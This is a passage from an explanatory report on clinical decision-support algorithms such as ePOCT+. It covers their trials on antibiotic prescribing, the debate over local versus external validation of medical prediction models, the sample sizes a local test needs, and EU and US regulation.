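ALMANACH, the first in the series, was a response to the decline in malaria. Its developers started from WHO's standard guidelines for childhood illness and revised them using a study of the causes of fever in 1,005 Tanzanian outpatients, according to *Managing the Sick Child in the Era of Declining Malaria Transmission*. Its successor, ePOCT+, covers more diseases and ages and adds simple tests for blood oxygen, haemoglobin, and C-reactive protein (CRP), a marker of inflammation that helps to show who needs antibiotics.

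Tan, Cobuccio and colleagues (2023), in *ePOCT+ and the medAL-suite*, explain how the system's design accounts for prevalence. Few children at these clinics have an illness that needs antibiotics, so several branches recommend antibiotics only if CRP is raised. A child with another serious condition is more likely to need them, so a lower CRP level is enough. In this way, the developers applied the arithmetic of prior and posterior odds in advance and built it into the rules.

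The Tanzanian version came first and served as a template for versions in Rwanda, Senegal, Kenya and India. In each country, small teams redrafted the rules to fit national guidelines and local diseases, and a panel of experts or health officials reviewed them. Clinicians can edit the rules by dragging boxes on a screen, without a programmer. The review takes longer. *The Tools for Integrated Management of Childhood Illness (TIMCI) study protocol* describes approval by the health ministry, tests on written cases and a pilot with health workers before release. These checks protect children from a bad rule, but a short outbreak could end before a new rule was ready.

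DYNAMIC, the project that introduced ePOCT+ in Tanzania and Rwanda, planned to make such changes routine. The Swiss Tropical and Public Health Institute describes a loop in which consultations supply anonymous data, one program checks for outbreaks, and machine-learning models generate proposed improvements to the rules. *A novel smart surveillance approach to strengthen health facility-based disease surveillance* reports on the development of the outbreak program in Tanzania, where it shows patterns in the recorded symptoms as they appear.

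Learning new rules from these records is harder, because ePOCT+ influenced what they contain. *Federated modular clinical decision support networks for collaborative learning in resource-limited settings*, which uses data from 92 clinics in the two countries, gives the example of a child who has had diarrhoea for less than 14 days. The algorithm always proposes acute diarrhoea for such a child, so a model trained on the records would predict that diagnosis perfectly without learning anything about the disease. The algorithm also requests some tests only on certain branches, so the records contain no results of those tests for children on other branches. Proposals for better rules would need diagnoses or outcomes obtained independently of the algorithm.

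#### The trials

Trials of these systems have mostly measured how often children received antibiotics.

| System and place | With the system | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| ALMANACH, Tanzania | 15.4% | 84.3% |
| ePOCT+, Tanzania | 23.2% | 70.1% |
| ePOCT+, Tanzania, with an observer present | 37.3% | 76.4% |
| ePOCT+, Rwanda | 24.5% | 70.5% |
| A similar system, Cambodia | 56.1% | 60.5% |

The ALMANACH figures come from the review *The impact of interventions to modify antibiotic use in children*, which also reports that after a week, 97.3% of children were cured with the system and 92.0% without it.

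The largest randomised trial covered 44,306 consultations at 40 Tanzanian clinics. Tan, Kavishe and colleagues (2023), in *A digital health algorithm to guide antibiotic prescription in pediatric outpatient care*, found that the much lower use of antibiotics did no detectable harm. After a week, 3.7% of children at the clinics using the system had not improved or had needed unplanned hospital care, compared with 3.8% at the other clinics. Health workers skipped the system for about a quarter of the children, but even if all of those children had received antibiotics, use would still have been 34 percentage points lower. *A cluster randomized trial assessing the effect of a digital health algorithm*, in which observers watched 450 consultations with younger children, found a smaller reduction, which also suggests that the larger study somewhat overstates the effect.

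The Rwandan trial was not randomised. *Effectiveness of a digital clinical decision support algorithm for guiding antibiotic prescribing* (Kulinkina, Rwandarwacu and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 health centres that used ePOCT+ with 16 that adopted it five months later. Recovery was similar, but 1.9% of children in the first group were admitted to hospital within a week, compared with 1.1% in the second. The researchers suspect that the first group's patients were already sicker, because they saw no clear difference when the second group adopted the system. But among all the children they followed up, admissions in the second group also rose, from 1.1% to 1.5%. Better detection of severe illness could explain some of this, but a randomised trial should test whether the system increases admissions.

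The antibiotic results were almost identical in the Tanzanian and Rwandan trials, even though about 19% of malaria tests were positive in the Tanzanian trial and about 3% in the Rwandan one. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use the system, with local revisions, in a third country.

Adjusting a system's rules to local diseases has little effect if health workers do not follow them. *Impact of an electronic clinical decision support algorithm (eCDSA) on antibiotic prescribing* describes a randomised trial of a comparable system, with CRP and oxygen tests, at 30 health centres in Cambodia. The trial detected no difference in prescribing, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large one. Health workers prescribed antibiotics to 46% of the patients for whom the system did not recommend them.

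Clinics with ePOCT+ also received training, new tests, regular visits from mentors, and charts comparing their prescribing with that of other clinics. The trials compared this whole package with ordinary care, so they cannot show how much of the benefit came from fitting the rules to local diseases. They also did not compare a system updated for seasons or outbreaks with one left unchanged. Testing this would require a trial in which half the clinics received the updates and the other half kept the old version.

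## Must a system be tested again in every place where it is used?

A hospital that has adjusted a system from elsewhere still has to find out how well it works. The usual evidence is an *external validation*, a test on patients from a hospital or period that was not in the developers' data. Many medical journals ask for one, and *Prediction models for immune checkpoint inhibitor-related cardiovascular toxicity*, a review published in August 2026, calls it a prerequisite for widespread use. Researchers disagree about how strongly a good result in one hospital suggests that the system will work in another.

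### The case for testing locally

In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue that a single external validation shows only how a model performed in one setting at one time. Patients and measurement procedures differ between hospitals and change over time.

One of their examples is a model that predicts which patients with COVID-19 will die in hospital. Researchers tested it on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries and found an average AUC of 0.77. They then used the spread of the results, which a single test could not have shown, to estimate how the model would perform at a new hospital. The AUC there would probably fall between 0.63 and 0.87, and if the model predicted 100 deaths, the actual number could be from 23 to 189.

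Diagnostic models may vary less in performance between places. In a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres in seven countries, 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at the other centres. The models' AUCs were between 0.90 and 0.95 at the cancer centres and between 0.85 and 0.93 at the others.

Futoma, Simons and colleagues (2020), in *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning*, question whether a system needs to work outside the place where it was built. In their invented example, hospital A builds a system that identifies patients at risk of a contagious bowel infection and helps staff prevent outbreaks. Hospital B adopts the system and gets poor results because, unlike A, it has no programme to control antibiotic use. B's poor results are no reason for hospital A to stop using a system that works for its own patients.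 Futoma and colleagues add that a system designed to work everywhere is often mediocre everywhere, and that suppliers profit from selling one product to every hospital.

*External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) proposes that each hospital test a system repeatedly on its own patients. The hospital would start with past records, then run the system in "silent mode", recording the predictions without acting on them and comparing them with what happened to the patients. It would use these data to adjust the system, and would repeat the tests for as long as the system was in use. The adjusted version would need testing on further patients.

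The idea has support outside these three articles. *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) describes a collaboration called CANAIRI and the value of evaluating AI locally.

### The case for testing widely

A system can pass a local test by relying on patterns in how the hospital works rather than on signs of the disease. Van Calster and colleagues describe a neural network for detecting hip fractures on X-rays. Its AUC was 0.78 on new patients from the same group of hospitals. When researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were of similar age, sex, weight for height, pain and recent falls, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the scanner and the urgency of the request, it fell to 0.52, barely better than guessing.

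Futoma and colleagues would reply that information about local practice is often highly predictive, so a hospital should be free to use it. But the doctor who marked a request as urgent already suspected a fracture. If the network's output mainly reflects that urgency, a doctor who treats it as new evidence counts the same suspicion twice. Such local information could also disappear when the hospital buys a new scanner, and the hospital might not notice until the next test.

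Futoma and colleagues defend some shortcuts, but they want developers to check whether a system is right for the right reasons. They give the example of pneumonia patients with asthma, who died less often than other pneumonia patients because they received more intensive care. A system could learn from this that asthma lowers the risk of death. They also accept that only data from several centres can show whether a model works at a new institution.

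Local records can also contain wrong diagnoses, so a system can pass a local test by repeating the doctors' mistakes. A system tested at the Tanzanian hospital that overdiagnosed malaria could have passed in this way.

Many hospitals also lack the staff or money for local studies. Nong and colleagues (2025) surveyed American hospitals and found that 61% of those using predictive models had checked the models' accuracy on local data. Hospitals with higher profit margins were more likely to have done so. Mitchell, Dee and Celi warn in *Generalisability through local validation* (2021) that regions with little data are repeatedly under-represented in medical AI research, which may worsen global health inequalities. Hospitals that differ most from those in the training data may therefore be the least able to test the system themselves.

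Marconi and Cabitza (2025) call external validation essential for systems to be reliable across settings. Van Calster and colleagues recommend wide testing as well as a local study before use, but they object to journals requiring a single external validation from developers, because developers might report only a favourable one. They add that even good results in tens of places would not guarantee success in the next.

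Testing a system in many hospitals does not guarantee that it will work in another, but a hospital can reasonably act without a guarantee and use the results to judge how much it needs a test of its own. Suppose two systems both have an average AUC of 0.85 across 20 hospitals. If the first ranges from 0.83 to 0.87, a local test of how well it ranks patients (its discrimination) would add little. If the second ranges from 0.70 to 0.95, a hospital would be unwise to use it without a local test. Both systems still need a local check of calibration, which usually varies more between places than discrimination does.

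A low AUC in a local test does not prove that the system is faulty. When researchers tested 104 models for cardiovascular disease on new patients, the median AUC fell from 0.76 in the original data to 0.64. About a third of that fall occurred because the new patients were more alike, which makes them harder for any model to rank.

### How many patients does a local test need?

Suppose a system detects 90% of patients with a disease at its original site, and a new hospital wants to check whether this sensitivity falls to 80% there. Among 80 local patients with the disease, the system would miss about eight if its sensitivity were still 90% and about 16 if it were 80%. If the hospital treats 13 or more misses as a warning, it has about a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 84% chance of detecting the fall.

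The total number of patients depends on how common the disease is. The table uses the British emergency-department figures for patients with acute abdominal pain, of whom 18.9% had appendicitis and 2.7% a perforated ulcer. With the number of patients in each row, the hospital has roughly an 80% chance of noticing the fall.

| Fall in sensitivity | Patients with the disease | All patients, for appendicitis | All patients, for perforated ulcer |
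|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 70% | 25 | 130 | 930 |
| 90% to 80% | 80 | 420 | 3,000 |
| 90% to 85% | 270 | 1,400 | 10,000 |

Collecting 80 cases of appendicitis would take about ten months at the rate the Leeds surgical unit saw patients in 1971, and collecting 80 perforated ulcers would take more than ten years. By then the system, the patients and the doctors would probably all have changed. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that requires even more cases, at least 100 to 200 patients in the smaller group (usually those with the disease).

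Testing a system again requires a reliable final diagnosis for every patient, including those the system classed as free of the disease. If 2% of the people in a tuberculosis screening programme have the disease, finding 80 cases means giving about 4,000 people a laboratory test.

False alarms are easier to study, because most patients do not have the disease. About 120 patients without it would be enough to detect a fall in specificity from 80% to 70%, and the Leeds emergency department saw that many in less than two months.

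A small test can also detect a very large failure. In Finland, the abdominal-pain program recognised only 22% of bowel obstructions. If a hospital expected 90% and the true figure was 22%, five patients with an obstruction would usually be enough to show the problem. A small hospital can therefore check for failures this large on its own, but it needs cases from other hospitals to detect a moderate loss of accuracy on a rare disease. Ten hospitals like the one in Leeds could collect 80 perforated ulcers in about a year, though the result would be an average for the ten.

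### Doctors who move

It may seem unfair to require that a computer program be tested again in each new place, since doctors also learn from particular patients in particular places. A surgeon who trained in Leeds and moves to Mexico still has expectations formed in Leeds, yet hospitals do not usually measure a new surgeon's sensitivity in diagnosing appendicitis.

Futoma and colleagues answer that trained clinicians, unlike machine-learning systems, are capable of "gracefully adapting to new circumstances", but they give no evidence. The economist David Molitor provided some in a 2018 study of American cardiologists who moved between regions. If doctors in the new region used an invasive heart procedure ten percentage points more often than those in the old one, the newcomer's own use rose by six to eight points within a year and did not change further.

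That is fast, but it concerns treatment, and it may reflect local equipment or pressure from colleagues more than a better understanding of the patients. Copying colleagues helps only if they are right. A newcomer to the Tanzanian hospital who followed local practice would have learned to overdiagnose malaria.

Doctors who have not moved can also misjudge how likely a disease is. In 2021, Morgan and colleagues asked 553 American practitioners how likely a described patient was to have pneumonia after a positive chest X-ray. The median answer was 95%, but the evidence supported 46–65%. The health workers in Kano who planned so many malaria tests in the dry season may have had the same problem.

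The best evidence in the abdominal-pain studies that clinicians adapt to the place where they work is from Scotland, where the clinicians were equally accurate at all three hospitals but the program was not. Those clinicians may have worked there for years, though, so we can't infer much about newcomers from this result. Feedback also seems to matter, since De Dombal's group reported in 1974 that the Leeds surgeons' results improved during the ward trial and slipped back towards their earlier level after it ended.

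So doctors adapt imperfectly, and faster when they learn how their patients fared. A program with fixed percentages does not adapt unless someone changes it. Its mistakes can also affect every hospital that uses it, while a new surgeon's mistakes affect only that surgeon's patients. These differences justify testing programs more formally than doctors, though they also suggest that hospitals should give doctors more feedback than most do.

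Changes in staff can affect a program's accuracy too. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of 2,407 women with ovarian tumours in which the share recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from about 0% to 20% depending on which clinician had examined them. Some clinicians asked more thoroughly than others, and they disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy. A local test could therefore go out of date when a few doctors leave, even if the patients and the program stay the same.

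### Compared with what?

A system that is less accurate in a new place than where it was developed may still be better than the care patients would otherwise receive. In the eight English hospitals, the abdominal-pain program was much less accurate than on the Leeds ward, but still did far better than the first doctors to see the patients had done before the trial. In Scotland, it did worse than the clinicians. For patients in either place, the comparison with local care matters more than the comparison with Leeds.

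The size of the benefit also depends on which local care the system is compared with. In the English trial, the computer added only about eight percentage points to what doctors achieved with the form alone. A paper form is cheap, so those eight points are a better guide to whether the computer is worth buying than the larger gain over doctors with no help. Almost any system would pass if it were compared with no care at all, and this could become an excuse for sending inadequate systems to poor hospitals.

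A computer and a person can be equally accurate but make very different mistakes. On the American submarines, the computer and the corpsmen were right equally often, but only the corpsman recognised that the sailor with the bleeding ulcer was in danger.

The system should be compared with local care, but this makes a local test harder to run. The hospital has to measure its doctors' accuracy as well as the system's, and then find out what the doctors do with the advice. Youssef and colleagues note that staff in different places respond differently to the same output. A test in silent mode cannot measure that response, because the doctors never see the output.

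Measuring a system's effect on patients requires a trial, and even the Nairobi trial, with 9,691 patients, was inconclusive about whether its tool reduced treatment failures. Few hospitals could run a trial that large. Most will have to rely on trials elsewhere for evidence that a system benefits patients, and run their own tests to check that it is about as accurate as it was in those trials.

### What the rules require

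The European Union's AI Act comes closest to writing the 1981 argument into law. Article 10(4) requires the data used to develop and test a high-risk system to take account of "the specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of its intended use. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, limits this to what the system's intended purpose requires. For systems that do not learn from data, such as hand-written rules, the requirement covers only the test data.

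Most diagnostic software counts as high-risk because device law requires an outside body to assess it. The duty falls on the maker, so a company selling an abdominal-pain program across Europe would have to consider that appendicitis was more than twice as common in the central and eastern European database as in the six German departments. It would not have to test the program in every hospital that bought it.

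None of this applies to medical devices yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, sets 2 August 2028 as the starting date for them. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify where device law already gives equal protection, and it can limit the AI Act's duties there. These include the duties in Article 10, so the geographical requirement may never apply in full to diagnostic systems.

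According to Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*, a Commission proposal from December 2025 would have exempted medical devices from the Act's high-risk requirements. Health Action International objected to similar amendments in Parliament in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), arguing that devices would keep the "high-risk" label but lose the obligations that gave it meaning. Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences* reports that Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 to keep devices within the Act's full scope. The law on medical devices is also under revision, and Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported in late November that Parliament would vote on the revision in December.

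Hospitals have lighter duties under the AI Act. They must follow the maker's instructions, monitor the system, report risks, and ensure that any input data they control suit its purpose. The Act does not require them to measure the system's accuracy on their own patients before using it. The 2026 regulation allows them, under strict conditions, to use sensitive data such as ethnicity to check for bias, but does not require them to do so.

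In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also deals mainly with makers. In January 2025 it issued draft guidance, which is not binding, encouraging them to plan how they would monitor AI devices after sale. In September 2025 it asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of these devices in real use. The FDA can also approve a maker's plan for future changes to a device, including changes that adapt it to one hospital, so the maker does not need new approval for each change the plan covers.

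A 2016 law exempts certain decision-support software from FDA regulation if doctors can review the basis of its advice for themselves, though not software that analyses medical images. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on decision-support programs and became more permissive about some that give a single recommendation. A hospital using an exempt program cannot assume that any regulator has checked how it performs on patients like its own.

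Two sets of voluntary standards could at least help a hospital judge whether a published test is relevant. TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for studies of prediction models, asks researchers to describe where their patients came from, how the test patients differed from the original ones, and how they dealt with differences in performance between hospitals or countries. A 2025 extension covers large language models. STANDING Together, published in December 2024, asks those who compile health datasets to document who is in them and who is missing, and asks developers to check how their systems perform in different groups. Both leave the work to researchers and developers, and neither sets a minimum accuracy for systems.
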